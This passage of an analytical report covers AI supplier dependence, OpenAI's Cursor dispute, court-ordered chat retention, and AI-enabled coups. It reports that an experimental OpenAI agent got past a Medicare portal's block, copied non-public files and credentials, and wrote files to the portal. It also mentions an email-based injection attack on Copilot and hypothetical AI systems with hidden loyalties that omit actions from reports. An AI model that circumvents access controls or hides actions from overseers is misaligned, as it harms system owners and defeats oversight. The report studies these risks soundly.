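The case against concentration is weaker because banks' own computers are also unreliable. Figures published by the Treasury Committee in March 2025 show that nine large UK banks and building societies had at least 803 hours of unplanned outages in roughly two years. That is an average of more than 40 hours a year for each firm, compared with about 15 hours for the AWS outage. The comparison is rough, because some of the banks' outages affected only one service and some began with a supplier. Still, a company that employs thousands of engineers to run data centres can probably run them better than most banks can.

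Sharing a cloud supplier can reduce banks' total downtime but make each hour of it more harmful. In an invented example, twenty banks run their own systems, and each is down for 40 hours a year at different times, a total of 800 bank-hours. They all move to a cloud supplier that is down for only 10 hours a year, which cuts the total to 200. But customers can no longer pay with another bank's card during an outage, because all twenty banks are down at once. The move is worthwhile unless an hour of outage does more than four times as much harm per bank when it hits them all together. That is almost certainly not the case for a short interruption to loan applications, but it might be for card payments on the last Friday before Christmas.

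The same reasoning applies to shared AI models. In the fraud example, two banks with correlated errors each missed 5% of patterns, and 3.1% got past both. If each bank instead built its own weaker system, with independent errors and a 10% miss rate, only 1% would get past both. The industry would be better protected against a scheme that works everywhere, but each bank would miss twice as much fraud as before. No bank has a good commercial reason to make that choice alone, which is a better argument for involving regulators than the size of any one supplier.

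techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that British finance does not need to own its technology as long as it has control and a choice of suppliers. Its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some firms show how it can work. Form3 runs its payment service on several clouds at the same time, so it can keep payments moving when one of them fails, by the account of its chief legal officer in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026).

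AI models are harder to interchange than clouds, because two models can give different answers to the same request. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026) describes an approach from recent UK regulatory material on cyber defence, which places a layer of software between a firm's systems and several models so that the firm can compare or replace the models. For fraud, a bank could also run an older statistical system alongside the language model. The older system would miss more fraud on its own, but it would probably miss different cases. The bank would then have to investigate alerts from both systems, including more false ones, and some customers would have to explain ordinary purchases.

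## Software companies that depend on a competitor's model

Unlike banks, makers of programming tools often compete with the companies that sell them AI models. Cursor, a code editor with AI assistance, offers models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own coding tools. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, then reversed the decision before it took effect.

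### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. The purchase therefore made Cursor, a customer of nearly four years, part of a rival.

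Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed November 12 as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites Twitter's breach of its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers.

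The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI chose the longest notice it could, 76 days, and kept its existing models available in the meantime. But it refused to supply future models, starting with Astra, because it felt more responsible for how customers used such a capable system.

The fear of distillation is reasonable, because every answer OpenAI sold through Cursor would pass through software owned by a company that trains competing models. OpenAI also had an unstated commercial motive, since some programmers who lost its models in Cursor would probably have moved to Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Either motive would have led to the same notice, so the notice alone can't show which mattered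 more.

On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. On December 2 OpenAI and SpaceX announced an agreement to keep OpenAI's models in the tool and add the newer ones, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

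OpenAI attributed its reversal to technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on the use of its models and their answers. It did not describe the protections, and Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays other, unconfirmed explanations from TechCrunch, such as OpenAI's wish for more revenue before it goes public. Musk still controlled SpaceX in December, so a change of owner can't explain the reversal.

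### What Cursor's customers lost

Cursor's customers kept access to the OpenAI models they already had, but those who relied on a Cursor subscription had to wait about three months for Astra.

Cursor's users would have lost more if the cutoff had gone ahead. A programmer could still have connected a personal OpenAI account to Cursor and paid OpenAI for each request. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that this would have worked for chat and for agents on the programmer's own computer, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents or scheduled automations. A company whose Cursor automation checked its code every night with an OpenAI model would have had to choose another model or rebuild the automation elsewhere.

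OpenAI also suggested installing its Codex extension inside Cursor. Both suggestions would have kept the customer buying from OpenAI, and the second would have replaced Cursor's coding agent with OpenAI's.

The simplest substitute for OpenAI's models was another model in Cursor's menu, which included Claude, Cursor's own models and Grok 4.5, which Cursor had released jointly with SpaceX's AI division in July. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's model traffic. He had an obvious reason to play down the loss, and some customers may have used only OpenAI's models. But if the figure is roughly right, Cursor did not depend on OpenAI, because most of its service would have continued without a replacement.

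### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, another AI coding tool, had much less time to adjust when Anthropic cut its supply in June 2025. Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before removing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for three Claude models, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that ran Claude, but not enough for all its users. It stopped offering these models directly to free users, let them connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

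Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the reported deal was the main reason, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also blamed a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

The takeover fell through, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought Windsurf in July instead. On July 16, Windsurf announced that paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. By then, its customers had had a worse service for about six weeks because of the planned takeover.

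| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Trigger | Reports of a sale to OpenAI | Completed sale to SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| Service withdrawn | Nearly all direct capacity for three Claude models | New models only |
| Supply restored or widened | About six weeks later | About three months after the notice |

The length of notice mattered most. Both tools had other models to offer, but Windsurf had only days to find computing capacity for its existing customers.

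### How a supplier can squeeze a rival

A developer that sells model access to a rival software company can see how many requests the rival sends and how fast its business is growing. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to read some of the requests. The developer sets the price of the model, which may be the rival's largest cost, and decides which customers get capacity when it is short.

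A model developer can use pricing to hurt a rival without refusing it access to the model. In a hypothetical example, an independent coding tool charges $20 a month and pays the developer $15 of that for the model, which costs the developer $8 to run. The developer can sell its own tool for $14 and still earn $6 after running costs, but the independent tool would lose $1 a month on each customer if it matched that price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. Customers may welcome the lower price at first, but it could rise once the independent tool has closed.

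A model developer can have the same effect by favouring its own product when capacity is short. Outsiders would find such favouritism hard to prove, because the shortage Kaplan cited was a believable reason to ration Claude whether or not Windsurf was about to join a rival.

A supplier also loses money by refusing service, and the customer may move to another supplier. Sometimes the customer also has something the supplier needs. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Clubic, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If so, Anthropic supplies models for Grok Build while renting computers from the company that owns it, and each could seriously hurt the other. The maker of a small coding tool, with no data centres to rent out, doesn't have this protection against losing access to a model.

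SpaceX now has similar power over model developers. It owns the menu where programmers choose between Grok and its competitors, so it could make Grok the default or charge more for other models. It says it will keep supporting a variety of other companies' models.

### Concentration from chips to applications

A standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market:

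HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where each *s* is a company's share in per cent. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten companies with equal shares give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Calculating the index exactly requires every company's share, but the combined share of the three largest is enough to calculate a minimum. The sum of their squared shares is smallest when the three shares are equal. In the UK survey of financial firms, the top three cloud companies had 79% of cloud relationships, so the index for cloud was at least 3 × (79/3)², or about 2,080.

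| Layer | Evidence | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia sells well over half of specialised AI processors | Above 2,500 from Nvidia alone |
| Cloud | Top three: 79% of relationships in UK finance | At least 2,080 |
| Models | Top three: 54% of relationships in UK finance | At least 972 |
| Applications | Five large companies compete in coding agents, alongside smaller ones | Unknown without their shares |

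By these figures, chips and cloud services are therefore highly concentrated, while models could be above or below the 1,800 threshold. The survey counts relationships in one country's financial industry, so an index based on worldwide sales could be quite different.

The Cursor purchase mattered because it gave one of Cursor's suppliers a new reason to stop serving it, but the index does not measure this either. When two companies in the same market merge, the index rises by twice the product of their market shares. If Cursor had held 20% of the market for coding tools and SpaceX's existing tool 1%, the purchase would have added only 40 points, and the market would have looked almost unchanged. All five large companies that sell coding agents also develop AI models, so competition among them does not guarantee that the maker of an independent tool can buy a model on fair terms.

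### How hard it is to switch

Programmers can often change models in seconds. Grok Build supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as some open-weight models. The open-weight models may be good enough for routine coding even if they lag on harder work, such as finding software flaws. The best model changes often, which gives toolmakers a reason to support models from several developers. A supplier that refuses service risks losing the customer to a rival's next model.

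Customers of hosted models regularly have to change models, even when they are happy with their supplier. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring these models from its service for other companies' software. The retiring version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a business that adopted it immediately could use it for about 16 months. Software that still requests GPT-5 after the deadline will get an error.

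TecAdmin is a small technology site, but its comparison of OpenAI's list prices gives a useful idea of what such a change costs. Suppose a business sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens of text a month and receives 100 million tokens in answers:

| Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, retiring | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper new model | $150 |

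A business that tests Luna and finds it good enough would pay less than a third of what it would pay for the model OpenAI recommends. Falling prices therefore help customers who can measure whether a cheaper model does their work well. A business without such a test will probably take the recommended model, since a bad answer to a customer could cost more than the saving.

The amount of work needed to switch varies just as widely. Changing the model's name is enough for most code, according to TecAdmin, but some settings that worked with GPT-5 don't exist on its replacements. If a customer has adapted a model with its own data, the adapted version stops working on the same day as the original, so the customer has to adapt a new one. GPT-6.1 Terra can use outside tools only through a newer OpenAI interface. Rewriting an agent for that interface keeps it working with OpenAI but may make it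 harder to move to Anthropic or Google later.

*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) describes other ties to a supplier, including prompts, project rules, stored memory and agents' working procedures. If a coding tool has learned over a year that a team never changes its payment code without a second review, a new tool may skip that review until someone teaches it the rule. Text files of instructions are easy to move, but memory held by the supplier may not be.

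Bundling also gives companies a financial reason to stay with one provider. A company that has committed to spend a fixed sum with a cloud provider can often count what it spends on that provider's AI models towards that sum. Buying a slightly better model elsewhere would then be an extra expense, which the improvement might not justify.

This evidence makes it unlikely that one developer could control the whole coding market by refusing service. A programmer can choose another model from a menu with almost no work. The risk is greater for a business that has built agents around one model and has no tests for comparing alternatives. The Pentagon is an extreme case, having given itself 180 days to remove Claude.

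### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have mostly studied the links between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make switching harder and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under its merger rules, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. No authority prevented SpaceX from buying Cursor, and the deal closed about two months after the companies agreed to it.

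Existing law makes it difficult to force a developer to supply a rival. US companies are free to choose their customers, with narrow exceptions. European law is stricter towards dominant companies, but a rival usually has to show that it cannot compete without the product. Cursor would have struggled to show that while it was selling Claude and Grok and sending only 5% of its traffic to OpenAI.

The European Union has made it easier to leave a cloud supplier. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that cloud customers can switch on two months' notice and move their data and software within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge them for switching. Nobody has ruled on whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service under these rules. Even if it does, the rules don't protect customers whose supplier wants to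 drop them.

A minimum notice period for suppliers could fill that gap. OpenAI would object that it must be able to cut off a customer that is distilling its models or helping criminals, so the rule would need an exception for serious misuse, backed by evidence that an outsider could check. The rule would have made little difference to Cursor, whose contract already provided 76 days' notice. Windsurf could have used the time to buy more Claude capacity from other companies, though it might never have needed that capacity, because its sale to OpenAI collapsed within weeks.

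## OpenAI's chat logs and the Australian Medicare incident

Suppliers of AI models can end up with information that people never expected them to have. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until OpenAI told it almost three months later.

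### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had trained its models on Times articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. To show how often ChatGPT did so, the Times and other publishers wanted records of its answers to real users. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats, which OpenAI called speculation.

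On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete. A district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. It did not apply to every product:

| Product | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted data? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller businesses | Yes |
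| Models that customers connect to their own software, on standard terms | Yes |
| The same models under a zero-retention agreement | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | No |

A five-person law firm on the Team plan therefore had the same protection as someone with a free account, while a large firm on Enterprise was exempt.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. The company went back to its usual deletion schedule, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

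### Why a promise to delete can give way

A company's agreement with a user to delete a chat does not bind a court, which can order a party to a lawsuit to keep evidence. Otherwise, any company could get rid of awkward records by promising its customers to destroy them. Suppliers' terms usually allow for such orders, as OpenAI's business terms do.

ChatGPT users had little say in whether their chats were preserved. One asked to join the case to object, and Wang refused. Preserving a chat is much less intrusive than disclosing it, and OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the archive. But someone could still steal the archive, and other litigants or the police could request it.

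A zero-retention agreement gives stronger protection than an enterprise account because the supplier does not store the conversations, so there is nothing for a court to preserve. OpenAI did store enterprise customers' chats, and they were exempt only because the court left them out of its order. Another judge could include them. Neither arrangement protects copies that the customer keeps, because a court can demand those from the customer.

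### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked to read a sample of 120 million chats, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026.

The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order, so it would mainly contain chats that users had chosen to keep rather than the deleted ones.

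OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers reasonably answered that nobody can work out how often ChatGPT copies articles without counting the chats in which it doesn't. Chats on other subjects could also help OpenAI's defence by showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for things other than reading the news.

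Before the publishers' lawyers saw the chats, OpenAI was to run software over them to remove names, contact details, passwords and similar information. Such software can easily remove a phone number, but it has more trouble with a sentence such as "I'm the only vet on the island and my husband has just been arrested". The experiments on re-identification showed that a language model can sometimes work out who wrote a text from details like these. Even if the software left identifying details in only one conversation in 1,000, that would be 20,000 conversations in the sample. A protective order also limited who could read the chats and what they could do with them, and these limits therefore matter at least as much as the software.

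The sample could easily include a regular user's conversations. The court estimated that OpenAI had stored tens of billions of logs. If there were 20 billion, the sample included one in every 1,000, and a person with 500 stored conversations had about a 40% chance that at least one was included.

### An agent in a government portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It also had an old website, separate from patients' accounts, where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was training an internal model to answer research questions using public information. One question was about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public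 products. When the website blocked its access to certain information, the model found a way around the block.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government in November show what happened next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out most of the sequence:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
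| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
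| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |
| October 6 | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach only because, after the Hugging Face attack in July, it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs to look for others.

The agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files from the portal and wrote files to it. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. This is believable because the portal held totals for groups of people. Such totals can occasionally reveal something about individuals, for example if only two people in a small town take a particular drug, but no one has reported that the files contained such figures.

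OpenAI's description of the breach became more serious over time. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the later statement quoted by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An intruder can sometimes use stolen credentials to enter a second system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the evidence available in September showed no wider compromise of the network.

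OpenAI also told the authorities how its agents had used three other Australian government websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called these interactions "entirely normal" and said they had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by OpenAI's account, a model obtained internal settings and logs, as well as public figures, from the New South Wales crime statistics office. Agents also retrieved settings and survey totals from Victoria's health department, and OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders were supposed to have access to them. The material from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare seems to have been public. OpenAI says none of the three cases involved individuals' records.

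### Learning about a breach from the company that caused it

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to notify the government, and the company was responsible for most of the delay. Of the 92 days before his office knew, OpenAI took 54 to record the incident and another 29 to send an email. Government staff took the remaining nine.

The email went to an address where members of the public can report security problems to Services Australia. Staff checked it once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the message. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice. If so, OpenAI had a much more direct way to tell the government than a public inbox, though the article does not establish whether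 Altman knew about the breach at the time.

At the October 6 hearing in Sydney, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI held back while it tried to establish the facts. Waiting can prevent a false alarm, but it also left Services Australia unaware of an open weakness in its website. Someone with worse intentions could have exploited it during those 29 days.

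According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security team, but nothing in the released timeline suggests that it noticed the agent in June or over the next 12 weeks. An agency might reasonably watch a statistics website less closely than a patient database. Still, the government depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach, for much of what it knew about the files, and for the timing.

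More than 100 organisations around the world received similar notices from OpenAI. Some may already have known. Those that did not, like Services Australia, could not tell whether a company was silent because nothing had happened or because it had not finished looking.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. As a result, the company told the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is a large improvement on 83 days. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Outsiders still have to trust both companies to look for such cases and report what they find.

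### What the inquiries have found

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. At the first public announcement, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

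On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It did not publish the full report, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Marles said the report showed that Australia had very good cybersecurity protections. His claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's failure to detect the breach, and without the full report the public can't see how the reviewers addressed that failure.

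The government's actions suggest it saw a wider problem with old systems. Services minister Katy Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected website. The Home Affairs department also ordered an inventory of systems across the government, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

No criminal case has followed. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This leaves open whether OpenAI or anyone there broke the law.

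### Agents with access to a firm's records

A company that connects an agent to its email, documents and customer database lets it read the kind of material that the Medicare agent reached only by getting around a refusal. The portal breach is only indirect evidence about such products, because it involved an experimental model with fewer safeguards. Incidents with commercial products are better evidence of the risk.

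In August 2025 thieves stole the access keys of Drift, an AI sales chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the keys to copy records directly. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The thieves relied on the access that customers had given the product, not on a fault in the chatbot's model. Earlier that year, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak information from its user's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

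The Drift theft is the stronger evidence because the thieves took real data. It suggests that a firm should first limit what an agent can open. An assistant that only arranges meetings needs access to a calendar but not to ten years of email. Telling it to ignore the email is a weak substitute for blocking access, since the Medicare agent kept going after a website had refused its request.

Agents also extend the retention problem to people who have never used ChatGPT. Suppose an accountancy firm on the Team plan had let ChatGPT read letters from its clients in the summer of 2025. Any passages ChatGPT quoted in its answers would have gone into the logs. OpenAI would have had to keep those logs even if the firm had deleted the chat, and the clients would probably never have known.

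A zero-retention agreement would have prevented that, but a firm that keeps no record cannot find out what its agent opened. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it had stored its agents' activity. A firm can resolve much of this conflict by keeping the agent's log itself, with strict limits on who can read it, and having the supplier store nothing. A court could still order the firm to hand over the log, but the firm could contest the order, unlike the user whom Wang turned away.

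The contract can also name a person whom the supplier must tell about a breach, and set a deadline in hours. Services Australia could not have negotiated such a term with OpenAI over this portal, because the agency had not bought the agent, which visited the portal uninvited. Only a law, such as the reporting duty Australia now plans, could have required OpenAI to tell the agency sooner.

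## Whether AI in government could make a seizure of power easier

Some researchers think that AI doing officials' work could one day help a small group take over a country, or stay in power after losing the right to it, because software cannot resign as an official can. The acting head of the US tax agency, for example, resigned when the agency agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. Nobody seems to have tried to seize power this way, so the case for this risk rests on argument, the history of coups and how AI systems behave in other work.

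### The coup argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the argument in a 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper, starts with how people stage coups without AI. The comparison matters because the argument depends on what plotters have needed from other people until now. In outline, it runs:

1. To take or keep power, leaders have needed many soldiers, officials and experts, who could refuse.
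2. AI may become able to do much of their work.
3. A few people may control that AI.
4. A small group could therefore take or keep power with the consent of far fewer people.

The small group could be army officers, the managers of an AI company, or an elected president who ignores the limits on the office. The conclusion is only that a seizure would become easier, and it includes no estimate of how many leaders would attempt one. The second premise is mainly about future systems that could match leading human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design.

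The paper describes three conditions that would increase the risk. The most obvious is a government AI system built to obey one office-holder. In many countries, army officers swear loyalty to the constitution and can cite that oath when refusing an order. An AI system that carries out every order from the president's office has no such duty to anyone outside that office.

A system could also have a hidden loyalty to one person, perhaps a senior figure at the developer. It would do its normal work for everyone but favour that person when it mattered, and the officials using it would not know. A ministry can decline to buy a system that openly serves someone else, but it can discover a hidden loyalty only if someone competent and independent looks for one.

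The last condition is exclusive access to a model much better than any other. A group could have this because it runs the developer, or because the developer restricts who may use the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with models that find software flaws. Judges, legislators and rival parties would then have weaker tools to spot and respond to the plan.

### One ministry, with and without a plot

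In an invented example, an interior ministry runs the police, the identity register and the voter roll. The minister expects to lose the next election and wants to postpone it, remove opposition voters from the roll and detain likely protest leaders. This requires lawyers to draft a decree, clerks to change the roll, analysts to choose names and police to make arrests. If 200 people learn enough to object, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or warning someone outside, the chance that nobody does either is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If AI does most of these tasks and only ten people need to know, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

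All three conditions could help the minister. The ministry's system takes instructions only from the minister's office, so the clerks who once controlled the roll cannot stop changes to it. Parliament's investigators have an older model and miss the pattern in the deletions. If the supplier's owner secretly supports the minister, the system might also leave the deletions out of its reports to the electoral commission.

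The calculation exaggerates the change. Officials who see their colleagues comply may comply too, so the original chance of silence was probably higher than 2%. But copies of one model are much more alike than 200 officials, so they will probably either all refuse the minister's request or all accept it, with none objecting.

Over fifteen years, citizens could also lose control of the same ministry without anyone plotting it. The ministry begins by using a model to draft letters about residence permits. This is quicker and cheaper, so the finance ministry cuts the number of caseworkers. Later the model decides simple cases, and then the hard ones, because the people who understood them have retired. A resident who loses her permit because of an old error can no longer explain it to a caseworker with some freedom to help. Elections still take place on time, and a new minister promises to bring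 back human decisions, but nobody can train the staff, and the AI companies, which now pay much of the country's tax, oppose the plan.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of erosion could spread through whole societies. People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. A government that depends on taxes from people's work has reason to keep them educated and productive. It also needs enough of them to serve in the police and army, so it can't treat their families too badly.

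AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI companies produced most of the taxable income, the government would lose less by neglecting everyone else. If machines did most police work, the government would have less to fear from officers who disliked its orders. Laws that AI writes and interprets might become too complex for people to use without AI. Competition makes this process hard to stop, because companies that keep expensive staff may lose customers, and states that keep slow human procedures may fall behind their rivals.

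People could grow richer while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe people living comfortably but steadily losing influence, and "absolute disempowerment" to describe people struggling to obtain necessities such as food and land.

The closest historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens, can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and often give the public less say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how the state is funded. Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs its people to work, as every modern state has so far, and to pay tax.

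The residents of the invented country have not necessarily lost control for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI does not permanently disempower people who can still make the decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement. The new minister has the legal right to decide but no practical replacement for the AI system. If retraining caseworkers took three years, the ministry would have a serious dependency, but a determined government could still end it.

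### How often refusals have stopped power grabs

Attempts to take power often fail. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. Their count does not show how many failed because people refused to take part. Some plotters simply lost a fight or were caught early. Individual cases show more clearly what refusal can do:

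| Event | Who refused | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kapp Putsch, Berlin, 1920 | Civil servants, and workers who joined a general strike | The plotters gave up within days |
| Generals' revolt, Algiers, 1961 | French conscripts and some officers | The revolt collapsed within a week |
| Crackdown on protesters, Beijing, 1989 | General Xu Qinxian | The army replaced him and the crackdown went ahead |
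| Coup against Gorbachev, Moscow, 1991 | Special forces told to attack the Russian parliament | The coup collapsed after three days |
| Martial law, Seoul, 2024 | Some soldiers and officers, who stalled or held back | Parliament voted against it, and it ended within hours |

These cases are famous, so they probably make refusal look more effective than it usually is. They still suggest that one refusal seldom matters unless others follow. Xu commanded an army group, but his superiors found someone else to lead it. In Berlin, the plotters held the government buildings but could not get the officials inside to work for them.

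Research on mass protest supports the first premise, with some reservations. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against a government or an occupying power. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Campaigns did better when members of the security forces changed sides, though soldiers may also change sides because a government already looks likely to fall. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of the nonviolent campaigns begun since 2010 had succeeded, so governments were getting better at surviving protest before AI could replace many soldiers.

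Many leaders also face little refusal. When President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992, the army supported him and much of the public approved. A leader with that much support already has people's consent and does not need AI to replace it. AI would make the greatest difference to someone whose plan is so unpopular that, without AI, it would fail for lack of helpers.

### What present systems can replace

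AI can already do some of the office work that a seizure of power would require, such as reading files on millions of citizens. The analysts and clerks who once did this work could question it.

Replacing police and soldiers with AI is much harder. Someone still has to search a flat, guard a prisoner and hold a television station. Drones can do some of the killing in a war, but they are poorly suited to arresting one person in a crowd. Reliability is also a problem, and was one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Current systems could reduce the number of officials who know about a plan to seize power, but they could not supply most of the force needed to carry it out.

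This could change quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by people. It expects AI systems that do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and also warns of explosive industrial growth. The forecast extends recent trends in computing power and software efficiency well beyond anything yet observed, so it is weak evidence that robot police will exist by any particular year, but a better reason to settle the rules for such systems before they exist.

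The paper also lists takeover by the people who control very advanced AI separately from takeover by the AI itself. A plotter would have to worry about both. Someone who had dismissed the army and civil service would depend completely on the AI and have few people left to check whether it was still following instructions, so a cautious plotter might keep more people.

### Whether rivals, courts and states would hold a small group back

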